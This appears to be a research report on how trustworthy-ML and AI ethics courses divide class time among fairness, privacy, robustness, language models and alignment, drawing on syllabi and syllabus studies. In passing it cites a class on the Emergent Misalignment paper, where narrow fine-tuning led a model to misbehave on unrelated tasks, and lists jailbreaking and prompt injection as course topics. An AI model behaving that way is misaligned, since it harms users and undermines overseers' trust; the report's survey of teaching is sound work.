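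Fioretto's 2021 course at Syracuse had no sessions on fairness or language models, so both subjects grew in the later course. But the 2021 course was about security and privacy, while the later one is about the ethics of AI. The comparison therefore can't show that Fioretto changed priorities, only that the same teacher can divide time very differently when the course has a different aim.

Zhao's seminar had an overview of fairness in week 3 and a class on bias in language and vision-language models in week 5. These were 2 of its 11 content sessions (18.2%). A later week on civility and toxicity could also count, which would raise the share to 27.3%. Zhao opened the course description with social bias in large models and listed fairness, interpretability and robustness as areas where students would learn to do research. The seminar studied fairness in language models rather than treating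 the two as separate subjects. No week had alignment in its title.

Razaviyayn and Sharan treated fairness more mathematically. Their classes compared definitions of fairness and covered proofs that some of them conflict, so a risk score generally can't satisfy them all. They also taught multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups of people, not just on average. Fairness took up 2.5 of the 12 sessions (20.8%), half as many as privacy.

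None of their first eleven content sessions counts as a language-model session, but four of the twelve main papers listed for students to present are about language models. These four cover jailbreaking, safety training, fairness in chatbots and false answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, for example, appears beside a paper on discrimination and algorithms. An instructor can therefore bring language models into every unit through the readings without changing the number of language-model sessions.

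Liu gave fairness two lectures and three classes of student presentations. The presentations began with older papers on gender bias in image labels and word embeddings and moved on to language models. One paper tests whether language models' answers about disputed territory change with the language of the question. The last of these classes included two papers on aligning language models, so half of it counts as preference training. Fairness therefore took 4.5 of 24 sessions (18.8%).

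### Where fairness has one session or less

Bagdasarian's course had 18 sessions, with 7.5 on privacy and one (5.6%) on fairness. The fairness class's only assigned paper is about how differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others, so the class is partly an extension of the privacy unit. If the class is counted as half privacy because of that paper, fairness had 0.5 sessions (2.8%).

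At CISPA, fairness had 1 of 9 lectures (11.1%) but was the subject of one of the four equally weighted assignments. For that assignment, worth 10% of the final grade, students trained a classifier to have the highest possible demographic parity. This measure compares how often a model gives a favourable result to each group, whether or not the groups differ in other ways. An announcement for the 2024 edition, also called *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists the same subjects, so the course probably changed little. Neither list includes alignment or language models.

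TU Graz devoted 1 of 11 content sessions (9.1%) to fairness, a lecture by an invited specialist in April 2026. In the second half of the course, student groups gave ten talks on topics they had chosen. Three were about language models, covering false answers and guardrails, explanation, and attacks. None was about fairness, although it was one of the course's six main topics. The students' choices depended partly on what the lecturers offered, but they suggest that student preferences can also increase the time spent on language models.

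Among the sixteen courses, those that teach more on language models tend to teach less on fairness. Fairness averages 7.7% of the content in the eight courses with the highest shares of language-model sessions, and 14.8% in the other eight. The second figure falls to 10.8% without Arizona and Rensselaer.

A course's academic background could produce this pattern even if language models did not displace fairness. Instructors who teach security have an obvious reason to cover prompt injection and jailbreaking, and many of them gave fairness little or no time before ChatGPT. Cheng's course, for example, had one fairness session before it added language models and one after. Virginia is also an exception to the pattern, with language models in 24.0% of its sessions and fairness in 32.0%.

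### What sessions called alignment cover

Nine of the sixteen courses spent some class time on alignment, about 8.6 of 211 sessions in total (4.1%). The total is approximate because it counts both weeks and single classes as sessions. Before 2023, alignment took up 1 of 168.5 sessions (0.6%). Most of the increase is in preference training, which took up 5.5 to 6.5 of the 8.6 sessions, depending on how much of Gittens's alignment lecture is about training.

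The two Penn classes are the most certain examples. Liu's course covered preference training under fairness. One paper in the last class uses it to reduce bias, and the other generates preference data automatically to make models safer. Liu and Gittens both treated alignment largely as a way to stop a model from producing biased or harmful text.

Only one class clearly goes further. On 5 November 2025, Bagdasarian's students discussed *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that training a language model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. The result raises the question of what a model has learned from its training, which is close to the problem of goal misgeneralisation. Unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't require anyone to trick the finished model into misbehaving.

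The course still presented this as a security problem. The class was titled "Alignment Attacks" and came between classes on watermarks and on defences against prompt injection. Its assignment combined alignment attacks with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Half of the class therefore counts as robustness and half as the wider alignment problem. An attacker could use narrow training to corrupt a model deliberately, but a company could also do it by accident, and a course on attacks may not spend much time on the accidental case.

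Three other classes have titles too general to classify. Razaviyayn and Sharan scheduled "AI Safety, Alignment" for 3 December, after the project presentations, with no readings. Fioretto gave an introductory lecture on "Safety and Alignment" in both 2024 and 2025, but alignment did not come up again in the student-led classes on safety. Stanford's evaluation lecture had a similar item. The wider problem would have about 2.1 of the 211 sessions (1.0%) if it took up all the time in these three classes, and 0.5 (0.2%) if it took up none. Neither figure is strong evidence of growth over the single session at Delaware in 2021.

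Gittens also asked what the limits of alignment are. That question could lead to a discussion of models that pass their tests without having the intended goals, but the syllabus doesn't specify which limits are meant. The learning outcomes are more practical, and students are expected to measure alignment and to "algorithmically induce" it.

Some relevant teaching doesn't use the word "alignment". TU Graz had a lecture on shielded reinforcement learning, in which a separate component blocks any action that could break a formal safety rule. The table counts this lecture as robustness because shielding keeps a system within rules that people have already written down, but doesn't solve the harder problem of whether those rules match what people want. Students there also gave a talk on norm-compliant reinforcement learning, which would count as alignment under Gittens's definition.

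None of the sixteen courses lists catastrophic risk in a class title or reading topic. The nearest subjects were propaganda and misinformation in Bagdasarian's course and misinformation and manipulation in Zhao's. Both can cause serious harm, but neither title mentions mass casualties or loss of human control. The general safety classes might have covered these dangers. Even if none did, sixteen courses are too few to show that classes on them are extremely rare. If 17% of all combined courses had such a class, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of those courses about 5% of the time.

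### Courses without a countable schedule

No class-by-class schedule for fall 2026 was found, so the latest evidence comes from courses at Penn, Penn State and Graz in the first half of the year. Three course descriptions give some idea of the plans for fall. The University of Maryland's *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) lists robustness, uncertainty, fairness, transparency, values alignment and AI safety. KTH (2026) lists fairness first. *Computer Science 684* (Bagdasarian, 2026) lists "privacy, security, societal, and environmental risks", the same four areas as in 2025.

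Other recent courses also have clearer descriptions than schedules. UCLA Extension's online course from fall 2025, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists fairness, robustness, interpretability, privacy and accountability. Ullman's *CS 7880* (2025), a theory seminar at Northeastern, offered topics including privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, with the content to depend on students' interests. *CSC 5991* (2026), a course on language and vision-language models, teaches students to test for properties including fairness and privacy. It also teaches preference training and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles.

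The fourth is USC's *CSCI 699* (2026), on attacks, privacy and trust in large models. Its description includes alignment but not fairness. USC evidently uses the course number for more than one seminar, since Zhao's seminar a year earlier had the same number but a different title and purpose. A researcher who matched courses by number could easily conclude, wrongly, that USC had replaced fairness with alignment. A search for "trustworthy" alone could also miss early editions of ETH Zurich's course, which was formerly called "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence".

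Five of these seven descriptions name fairness, a higher proportion than the ten of sixteen courses that give it a full session. The difference may mean little, because a description can mention a subject that gets no class time. Penn's description would also count as naming fairness, but its schedule has no class on the subject.

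## What studies of many syllabi found

The schedules described so far come from a few dozen courses. Studies of syllabus collections cover hundreds or thousands, but most are about AI ethics courses, and most record only whether a topic appears in a syllabus, so a course with one class on fairness would count the same as a course with eight.

This limits what the studies can show about displacement. Stanford's course cut fairness from four sessions in 2021 to a sixth of a session in 2023, but a study of this kind would count it as covering fairness in both years. The studies are better evidence of how common a subject is, and of which subjects instructors favour in ethics courses and in technical ones.

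### Ethics courses and technical courses before 2020

Garrett and colleagues analysed 51 American courses: 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 universities, and 20 technical courses on AI or machine learning at 12 universities. They took the syllabi from an earlier survey of technical teaching and from a public list of technology ethics courses where instructors had added their own. Two researchers read the schedules, reading lists and course descriptions, agreed on a set of topics, and recorded which ones each course covered. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

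| Topic | Ethics courses that covered it (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Bias, including fairness and discrimination | 27 (87%) |
| Automation and robots | 22 (71%) |
| Law and policy | 17 (55%) |
| Philosophy and morality | 14 (45%) |
| Consequences of algorithms | 14 (45%) |
| Privacy | 10 (32%) |
| Future of AI | 8 (26%) |
| History of AI | 6 (19%) |

Many courses taught bias through the same cases, such as COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The figure for privacy is probably too low, because the subject also came up in classes on bias, regulation and automation. Garrett and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as a strong sign of each topic's importance, since the topics overlap.

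"Future of AI" is a poor measure of how many courses covered catastrophic risk because it includes the future of human jobs as well as superintelligence and the singularity. Some of the eight courses in this category may have discussed only employment. Garrett and colleagues counted discussions of AI as an existential threat, and of how people might build morals into AI systems, under philosophy and morality instead. They also left out any other category that appeared in fewer than five syllabi, so up to four of the 31 courses (12.9%) could have had a class on alignment without the subject appearing in the results.

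The technical courses came from the earlier survey, *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019), which examined 186 courses on AI, machine learning and data science at the 20 top-ranked American computer science programmes. Only 36 (19.4%) mentioned an ethics-related topic, such as privacy, fairness or bias, and some of those were courses devoted to ethics. Among the technical courses the share was 12%, even though the researchers gave courses the benefit of the doubt. These figures imply that about 20 of 170 technical courses mentioned such a topic.

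Garrett and colleagues analysed 20 technical courses and found that bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common ethics topics. Three of the courses covered differential privacy. They give no percentages for the other topics because most of these syllabi contained little detail. They suspect that many instructors taught bias and fairness as mathematical concepts, as several combined courses do.

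Most of the technical courses left ethics until the last two classes. One mentioned it on the first day, and another listed it only as something to discuss "if time allows". Two classes are 8% of a 25-class course.

Fairness also came near the end at Northeastern and in Arizona's plan, as did alignment at Delaware. Students may need the earlier material first, so a late slot doesn't prove that the instructor considers a subject unimportant. But late subjects are easier to cut short, as happened to AI safety at Johns Hopkins.

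The survey by Saltz and colleagues also shows that combined courses are unusual. About 88% of the technical courses' syllabi mentioned no ethics topic, so a combined course with a single fairness session probably covered ethics more fully than most machine learning courses of the time. However, instructors may teach topics that their syllabi omit, and the survey covered only well-known American programmes.

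### Sorting syllabi by their words

In a larger study, *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) used a computer instead of human coders to analyse 166 AI ethics syllabi from 105 universities. They took 123 from the same crowd-sourced list that Garrett and colleagues had used. They found the other 43 by searching, mainly for courses outside North America and Europe, but 116 of the 166 (69.9%) were still North American. Because the two samples overlap, agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

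Javed and colleagues used topic modelling, which counts how often each word occurs in each syllabus, regardless of word order, and then groups words that tend to occur in the same syllabi. "Utilitarianism" and "deontology", for example, would probably end up in one group, because a syllabus that mentions one ethical theory often mentions the other.

In the version they used, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and every syllabus is a mixture of topics. One syllabus might be 40% one topic and 10% another. Researchers choose the number of topics, usually with the help of a score for how well the words in each topic fit together. The program doesn't name the topics, so two experts examined each topic's 15 most probable words and the syllabi in which it was prominent, then gave it a name.

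Five of the model's ten topics were about running a course. One of these had "grade", "email", "disability" and "plagiarism" among its leading words. The experts named the other five topics "media and society", "philosophy", "responsibility", "data security" and "applications".

Fairness is not one of the ten topics, although Garrett and colleagues found that 87% of the ethics courses they studied covered bias. The word "bias" ranks tenth under data security, after words such as "legal", "law" and "algorithm". Ethics isn't a topic either. The method picks out words that distinguish some syllabi from others, so it can miss a very common subject whose words appear in nearly all of them.

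A rare subject can disappear from the results because too few words refer to it. Suppose ten of the 166 courses had one class on alignment, each of those ten syllabi used the word five times, and the average syllabus across all the courses was 2,000 words long. "Alignment" would then account for 50 of 332,000 words, or 0.015%. With only ten topics available, and half of them taken up by grades and deadlines, using one for alignment would barely improve how well the topics fit the syllabi.

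Words such as "superintelligence" would more likely fall into a larger group, perhaps philosophy, whose leading words include "human", "future", "robot" and "machine". Javed and colleagues suggest that "robot" and "machine" may reflect worries about machines superior to humans, but also mention the ethics of using robots in elderly care or in war. The word list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. "Alignment" is especially hard to detect because syllabi also use the word for how assignments match a course's goals. A direct search for terms such as "value alignment" or "loss of control" would be a better test.

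Topic modelling, unlike simple topic counts, measures each subject's share of a syllabus, but as a share of its words rather than of lecture time. In courses from computer science departments, responsibility made up 23% of the content, data security and applications 21% each, philosophy 19%, and media and society 16%. An instructor could raise any of these figures by adding a long reading list, without giving the subject more class time. The collection of syllabi dates from January 2021, so it contains no evidence about courses taught after ChatGPT's release.

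*The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* compares 503 course descriptions and syllabi on AI, ethics and society (2022) and reports minimal overlap in their content. Combined courses with nearly identical titles also differ widely, so an average over many courses may not describe a typical one.

### A comparison of syllabi before and after ChatGPT

One study, *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024), comes close to testing whether coverage of fairness declined. It collected 45 AI ethics syllabi and compared those from 2023 onwards with earlier ones. It also sorted the syllabi by the similarity of their topic lists, which produced one general and philosophical group and another about technical matters or specific ethical concepts.

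Hooper and Lunn didn't publish enough detail to test whether fairness became less common in syllabi after ChatGPT. They present the comparison as a figure and add only that topics changed. They don't give the number of syllabi in each period, or how many covered fairness before and after. Data, bias, privacy and fairness were the leading subjects in their topic model, but the model combined all 45 syllabi, so it doesn't separate the two periods.

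Even with those numbers, the sample would be too small to detect a moderate fall. If 20 of 23 earlier syllabi (87.0%) and 15 of 22 later ones (68.2%) had covered fairness, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The study also compares different courses rather than successive editions of the same course, so a change in which instructors posted their syllabi could look like a change in teaching.

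### How much time ethics gets

Two recent studies recorded how many sessions courses spent on topics, as well as which topics they covered. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) examined 3,395 computing syllabi from India's top 100 engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75 of them (2.21%), at 22 universities. About 45 of the 75 courses gave AI ethics a single session, 15 gave it two, and 10 gave it a week (three to five sessions). About 5 were entirely about AI ethics.

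*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) found AI ethics in 83 of 955 AI-related syllabi (8.7%) from top American universities. Most of these 83 courses gave the topic only one or two sessions. The common themes were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

The three studies used different denominators, so these percentages do not necessarily show a decline from the 19.4% in the survey by Saltz and colleagues. The Indian sample includes computing courses of every kind, even those to which AI ethics has little relevance, such as operating systems. The other two samples contain only courses related to AI or data science. Saltz and colleagues also counted any mention of an ethics-related topic, whereas Mittal and colleagues required substantive content.

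The session counts are more useful for judging combined courses. Minhao Cheng's course at Penn State gives fairness one of its 19 sessions, which seems very little, but most of the 75 Indian courses gave no more time than that to AI ethics as a whole. One course in the Indian sample is titled "Trustworthy Machine Learning", but Mittal and colleagues don't report how it divided its time.

They also found no assessment explicitly devoted to AI ethics in any of the 75 courses, though exams and projects may have included some ethics content. Over 90% of the syllabi listed no reading specifically about AI ethics. By contrast, students at CISPA had a graded assignment on fairness, so a combined course can require more work on a subject than its single lecture suggests.

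Students may also learn about fairness in a separate course. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* cites a review of 250 computing programmes (2026), 33% of which required a standalone course on computing ethics. Instructors in programmes with such a requirement have a better reason to leave fairness out of a technical course. The review didn't count ethics taught within technical courses, so it can't show whether programmes with a required ethics course teach less of it in their other courses.

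### Studies that count safety or alignment

Searches found no study that measures time spent on alignment across many combined courses. A few newer studies count related topics. The most detailed is the Indian study, in which the 75 courses covered, on average, fewer than two of its eight themes.

| Theme | Share of the 75 Indian courses |
|---|---|
| Privacy, data governance and law | 42% |
| Policy and accountability | 32% |
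| Moral reasoning and ethical theory | 24% |
| How people and AI systems work together | 24% |
| Fairness and bias | 18% |
| Safety and robustness | 16% |
| Problems particular to generative AI | 11% |
| Justice and effects on society | 8% |

Safety and robustness appeared almost as often as fairness. The theme includes adversarial attacks, reliability, safe reinforcement learning and emerging risks from language models, so most of it fits the older engineering meaning of safety. The theme on generative AI combines value misalignment with misinformation and prompt injection. It appeared in 8 of the 75 courses (10.7%), so at most 8 taught value misalignment, unless instructors covered it under another theme. The real number could be much lower, because a course that covered only misinformation would also count toward the theme.

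The figure for fairness is surprisingly low compared with the 87% in American ethics courses. Most of the Indian courses were technical and had only a session or two for all of AI ethics, so instructors had to choose among themes. The figure for privacy was much higher, though that category also includes law and regulation, which Garrett and colleagues counted separately.

Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, used a language model to assess 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions, including some for courses on trustworthy machine learning and on governance. The model scored each syllabus on 20 criteria, such as whether the course discussed potential harms and ways to reduce bias. It was assigned four roles for this scoring, including instructor and department chair. In a separate step, it looked for themes across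 all the syllabi.

Fairness was a focus in 10 of the 18 graduate courses (55.6%) and 2 of the 6 undergraduate ones (33.3%). These shares are low for a sample that the researchers built partly by searching for fairness courses, which suggests that the model counted only prominent themes. Robustness, privacy and explainability appear in a longer list of other themes. Alignment and catastrophic risk do not appear at all, but the model could easily have missed a single class on either.

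The counts also depend on a model that made mistakes. When Andrews and colleagues first prompted it for general trends, its output included more syllabi than the collection contained. They then wrote more specific instructions and checked the counts by hand. This makes the published numbers more trustworthy, although themes the model missed are harder to catch than errors in those it found.

For *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) collected a different set of 24 syllabi, which gives some idea of how much attention AI ethics courses pay to advanced AI. The syllabi dated from 2023 to 2025, and 14 came from outside science and engineering. Hooper coded each topic once per course and sorted the 285 codes into four categories. Only 9 codes (3.2%) were about the future, including artificial general intelligence and the singularity. Present-day applications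 and harms had 127, practical guidance 93, and established foundations such as ethical theories 56.

The future of AI appeared in 26% of the courses Garrett and colleagues counted and made up 3.2% of the topics Hooper counted. These figures don't show that interest fell, because one is a share of courses and the other is a share of topics, of which there were about 12 per course. Hooper's nine future topics would represent 37.5% of the 24 courses if each came from a different course, but 12.5% if they came from three. Hooper's categories can't show a change in the coverage of fairness either, because fairness principles fall under practical guidance and algorithmic bias under present-day harms.

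*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) examines whether AI courses connect social harms to the technical mechanisms behind them. That could help distinguish a class on how bias enters a model from a general discussion of discrimination. But the project's first analysis covers only part of a 16-course collection, and its three broad categories don't separate fairness from safety.

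Topic lists from individual ethics courses show more clearly where alignment is taught. *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi* classifies most of its courses as philosophical or technical. Three of the eight philosophical courses list alignment as a topic, and none of the four technical courses do. Three courses cover both alignment and fairness, and their lists are detailed enough to compare the two.

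Liam Kofi Bright's course on ethics in AI has 11 weekly topics, beginning with bias and ending with alignment. Another course, from the London School of Economics, also has 11 topics. One covers fair prediction, and the tenth covers value alignment. A 2021 University of Florida course begins with the alignment problem, which it describes as a gap between human values and the values built into algorithms. It also has one topic on algorithmic bias and one on AI safety. All three courses list as many topics on alignment as on bias or fair prediction.

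These cases fit the earlier evidence that students could study alignment outside combined courses before 2023. They don't show that philosophy courses in general gave alignment equal time, because there are only three cases and only Bright's topics are described as weekly. Courses also differed in what they meant by alignment. A class on the gap between human and algorithmic values could spend most of its time on biased hiring systems, a topic that would come under fairness in a technical course.

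### Fairness in ethics courses and in combined courses

Ethics courses and combined courses differ most clearly in how often they cover fairness and privacy. The next table covers the schedules already counted by session, but uses the simpler method of recording only whether a subject appears. The last column includes the whole "future of AI" category for the ethics courses and preference training for the combined courses.

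| Courses | Some fairness | Some privacy | Some alignment, catastrophic risk or future of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 ethics courses, Garrett and colleagues | 27 (87%) | 10 (32%) | 8 (26%) |
| Ten schedules of combined courses, 2019–2022 | 7 (70%) | 10 (100%) | 1 (10%) |
| Sixteen combined courses, 2024–2026 | 12 (75%) | 13 (81%) | 9 (56%) |

Bias was nearly three times as common as privacy in the ethics courses. In the earlier combined courses, every schedule included some privacy, and three had no fairness. Part of the gap comes from how Garrett and colleagues assigned overlapping topics, but each subject also suits a different kind of course. An ethics instructor can teach discrimination through a news story about a court or an employer, while a security instructor can fill several classes with attacks that extract private data and methods that prevent them, as Fioretto did at Syracuse.

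Fairness can therefore be the leading subject in ethics courses and still get one session in a technical course at the same university. A student who takes only the technical course might hear about fairness just in that session, near the end of term.

The table also shows how much information is lost with the simpler method of recording only whether a course covers a subject. Some form of alignment appears in 56% of the recent combined courses but takes up an average of 4.5% of their sessions, compared with 11.3% for fairness. Alignment therefore appears in three quarters as many courses as fairness but gets only two fifths as much time.

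Mixing the two kinds of course could also produce a false decline. If a researcher compared the 31 ethics courses with the 16 recent combined courses, the share covering fairness would appear to fall from 87% to 75% after ChatGPT, even if no instructor had removed a class. Among the combined courses alone, the share with any fairness content rose slightly, from 70% to 75%, although the average proportion of class time spent on fairness fell.

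## What course documents say about the choice of subjects

Instructors rarely explain in their course documents why a subject gets the time it does. The few reasons they give are a lack of time, coverage in other courses and requests from students. Searches found no instructor of a combined course who gave a reason for leaving out alignment or catastrophic risk. Explanations for that omission rely on indirect evidence, such as how instructors define their courses, whose material they reuse and what else their universities teach.

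*Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to direct testimony about why instructors leave a subject out. It surveyed 138 university instructors, most of them in the United States, about a computing course they had taught. Forty-two had left ethics out. Some preferred to leave it to other courses or departments, and others gave technical topics priority, saw no connection with their material or did not control the curriculum. Instructors also cited a lack of time or encouragement, and a fear of distracting students from core concepts.

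Smith and colleagues don't report how many instructors gave each reason, and they warn that people interested in ethics may have been more likely to respond. Their results are evidence that some instructors omit ethics for these reasons, but we can only guess whether the same reasons apply to alignment.

### The instructor's field

The University of Toronto offers a course called "Trustworthy Machine Learning" (CSC2559H). The catalogue entry uses trust "in its broad meaning", but takes the topics from research "related to the broader study of security and privacy in machine learning". Students learn about attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The university uses the same definition under a second course code, ECE1784H. Neither entry mentions fairness, interpretability or alignment, so an instructor could spend the whole term on attacks and privacy and still cover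 everything in the description.

Several other courses have a similar scope. Jinyuan Jia's 2023 course at Penn State, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, covered security and privacy attacks and defences against them. A CISPA seminar, also called *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, covers research on the overlap between machine learning, security and privacy.

Two courses at the University of Illinois define trustworthy machine learning quite differently. The official description of CS 442 begins with security and privacy problems and lists attacks, defences, differential privacy and data valuation, which estimates how much each piece of training data is worth. The other course started from high-stakes uses such as credit scoring, predictive policing and hiring, and defined trustworthy models as fair, interpretable, robust and privacy-preserving as well as accurate. This difference could be due to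 the instructors' specialisms, since university policy can't explain it.

That explanation is still an inference, because none of these descriptions gives the instructor's research as the reason for the choice of subjects. One instructor in the survey by Smith and colleagues did give that reason for omitting ethics. This instructor, an expert on algorithms, felt uncomfortable teaching outside that field and wanted to defer to philosophers. But 67% of respondents felt confident about including ethics and only 15% did not, so a lack of expertise probably isn't the main obstacle for most of them.

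Another respondent had left ethics out of an algorithms course but would "definitely" have included it in a machine learning course, where the connection was obvious. By that standard, an instructor of trustworthy machine learning would struggle to call fairness irrelevant.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* argues that instructors who say they lack the training can still ask an ethical question without claiming to know the answer, and that students then learn how ethical reasoning differs from proving a theorem. This works for a discussion of whether a system should exist, but less well for a technical class on fairness or preference training, where the instructor has to know the methods.

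An instructor's field does not fully determine which subjects a course covers. CISPA is a security centre, but its summer 2024 lecture course *Trustworthy Machine Learning* included fairness as well as two planned sessions on model stealing.

The specialism explanation may apply to alignment too. A commenter on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* suggested that selection in academic computer science leaves few people with strong concerns about AI safety in a position to teach it, but gave no figures.

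### Copied descriptions and materials

Minhao Cheng's 2023 course description for HKUST repeats two of Toronto's sentences almost word for word, including the one about security and privacy, but omits the one about the broad meaning of trust. Cheng used the same text for *IST 597* at Penn State in 2026, with one small change that makes the emphasis on security and privacy more explicit. In the sentence about the literature students would read, "these questions" became "security&privacy questions in machine learning".

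Toronto's catalogue entries are undated, so it isn't certain that Cheng copied from Toronto. Both may have used an older text. Cheng is unlikely to be the source, because UBC had already used similar phrases in early 2022. The opening of Virginia Tech's *ECE 6514* is also very close to Toronto's, including the remark that trust has a broad meaning.

| Course with similar wording | Scope in the description | Fairness in the schedule |
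|---|---|---|
| Toronto, CSC2559H and ECE1784H | Security and privacy | No schedule found |
| Cheng, Hong Kong, 2023 | Security and privacy | 1 of 18 sessions |
| Cheng, Penn State, 2026 | Security and privacy | 1 of 19 sessions |
| Virginia Tech, ECE 6514 | Security, privacy and data quality | No schedule found |
| British Columbia, 2022 | Security, privacy, explainability, ethics and fairness | 0.33 of 6 sessions |

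Copying course descriptions can spread one department's emphasis. For example, a security researcher might write a description for a course on attacks and privacy, and an instructor elsewhere might borrow it for a course with the same name. The new instructor then looks for readings that fit the description, and students who enrol expect the subjects it lists. Fairness can be left out this way without anyone deciding that it matters less. The British Columbia course is evidence, however, that an instructor can borrow the phrasing and still widen the scope.

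Official descriptions can also stay the same when a course changes. The University of Illinois used the same opening description for CS 442 in fall 2022 and spring 2025, although Li added a talk on explanations and a class on foundation models in between.

A shortage of textbooks makes borrowing more attractive. Stoyanovich and Lewis found no comprehensive textbook when they designed their course in New York. Virginia Tech created ECE 6514 partly because textbooks and its existing courses did not cover recent research. The Tübingen textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, has since filled some of this gap, but courses that use it could adopt its emphasis. It covers generalisation to new conditions, explainability, uncertainty and evaluation. It also lists five core topics that it omits (fairness, privacy and security, abuse of AI tools, environmental concerns and governance), and alignment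 is in neither group.

Virginia Tech's CS 6804 is the only course found that credits another course for its materials. Wang (2024) wrote in *CS 6804* that they were adapted from Stanford's CS 329T. The course description names the same ten topics as Stanford's did in fall 2023, including fairness, privacy and toxicity.

None of those three topics had a class of its own. Wang planned 20 classes in which students would present a paper: 7 on groundedness, 5 on confidence and 8 under explainability, though one of those 8 was about attacks on language models. The last of the five invited talks that followed was about DecodingTrust, a set of tests for GPT models that covers eight perspectives, including stereotype bias and fairness. If the speaker gave each perspective equal time, those two took up a quarter of one session out of 25 (1.0%). In Stanford's own course that fall, fairness took up 1.9%.

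So Wang adopted Stanford's list of topics along with its neglect of fairness. The course may have covered more than the public page shows, because the schedule was tentative and Wang warned that the page would not change after 15 January 2024. But a Virginia Tech student could apparently have taken both CS 6804 and ECE 6514 without a full class session on fairness, even though the two courses resemble different earlier courses.

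Copying also makes courses weaker as evidence. Sixteen courses with no class on catastrophic risk are sixteen independent observations only if each instructor chose subjects separately. If six of them had taken their subjects from a single template, those six would count as one observation, leaving eleven in total. With sixteen independent observations, about 17% of all combined courses could have such a class and the sample would still include none of them 5% of the time. With eleven, that share rises to about 24% (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The real amount of copying is unknown because instructors seldom acknowledge it. Since copied choices aren't independent, the Stanford course and Virginia Tech's CS 6804 should not count as two separate cases of language models crowding out fairness.

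Before 2023, instructors who wanted to add alignment to their courses had little existing material to copy. In August 2022, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) presented a free online course from the Center for AI Safety, developed by Dan Hendrycks. TW123 and colleagues believed that no earlier course had introduced students to experimental research on AI safety, or had included the lectures, readings and assignments of an ordinary university course. They hoped universities would teach the new course, and Simon Fraser University later used some of its content.

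### Lack of time

SFU (2025) blamed a "limited time frame" for the topics it left out. The best evidence of how time runs short comes from Liu, whose Johns Hopkins syllabus contains both a tentative schedule and one headed "ACTUAL". The syllabus is dated "Spring 2022", months before ChatGPT's release, so language models can't explain the differences between the two schedules.

| Week | Planned | Actual |
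|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Guest lecture on AI ethics | Adversarial robustness |
| 3 | Robustness (two classes) | Distribution shift; distributional robustness |
| 4 | Uncertainty; distribution shift | More distributional robustness; guest lecture on AI ethics |
| 5 | Interpretability (two classes) | Uncertainty |
| 6 | Fairness (two classes) | Interpretability |
| 7 | Differential privacy; discussion | Fairness; student presentations |
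| 8 | Student presentations | Student presentations |
| 9 | Spring break | Spring break |
| 10 | Safety in sequential decision-making (two classes) | Midterm review; fairness |
| 11 | Human-in-the-loop learning (two classes) | Human-in-the-loop learning (two classes) |
| 12 | AI for social good; discussion | Safety in sequential decision-making; AI safety; privacy |
| 13 | AI safety; additional topics | Discussion of AI responsibility; project presentations |
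| 14 onwards | Project presentations | Project presentations |

Robustness continued into week 4, and uncertainty, interpretability and fairness each started a week late. The second half of the term had less time for its planned subjects because a midterm review and the rest of the fairness material took the week meant for sequential decision-making, and project presentations began a week early. Privacy moved the most, from week 7 to week 12.

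If each week's two classes were split equally among that week's subjects, AI safety and safety in sequential decision-making together fell from three classes to 1.33, and privacy fell from one to 0.67.

Liu doesn't explain the changes. A lack of time is the most likely reason, but student interest is another possibility. Students submitted a statement of interest in week 3, and Liu intended to tailor the material slightly to what they wrote. The course was limited to 15 students, so a few who wanted more on robustness could have influenced the choice of subjects.

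Time limits explain why an instructor has to leave something out, but not why one course omits alignment and another omits fairness. If Liu had started with AI safety, an overrun could have cut into the time for robustness instead. The Simon Fraser course spent nine hours each on robustness and privacy in the same term that it ran out of time for other topics.

Adding a subject also takes preparation. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 68.1% of instructors agreed that including ethics requires a substantial time commitment. One instructor expected to have to remove a topic or two and possibly change the grading system.

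*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* proposes a less disruptive method, in which the instructor spends about ten minutes on the ethical side of each major result. In a course with 18 major results, that would add up to 180 minutes, or two 90-minute classes. The instructor would still have to take this time from other material, but wouldn't need to remove a whole class. The extra teaching wouldn't appear in the schedule, so a course that used this method for fairness or alignment could look as if it had neglected them.

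### Separate courses on AI safety and fairness

Instructors may leave a subject out because their university teaches it elsewhere. The clearest statement of this reason is in *AI Safety & Alignment*, where Hazan told Princeton students that the AI safety seminar would not include fairness because "this important topic is covered in other courses". Hazan's course list, *Teaching*, dates the seminar to fall 2023.

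Amsterdam's combined course added responsible AI to a master's programme that, according to Lucic and colleagues, concentrated on the technical side of machine learning. That focus helps explain why the programme's students asked for a course on the subject.

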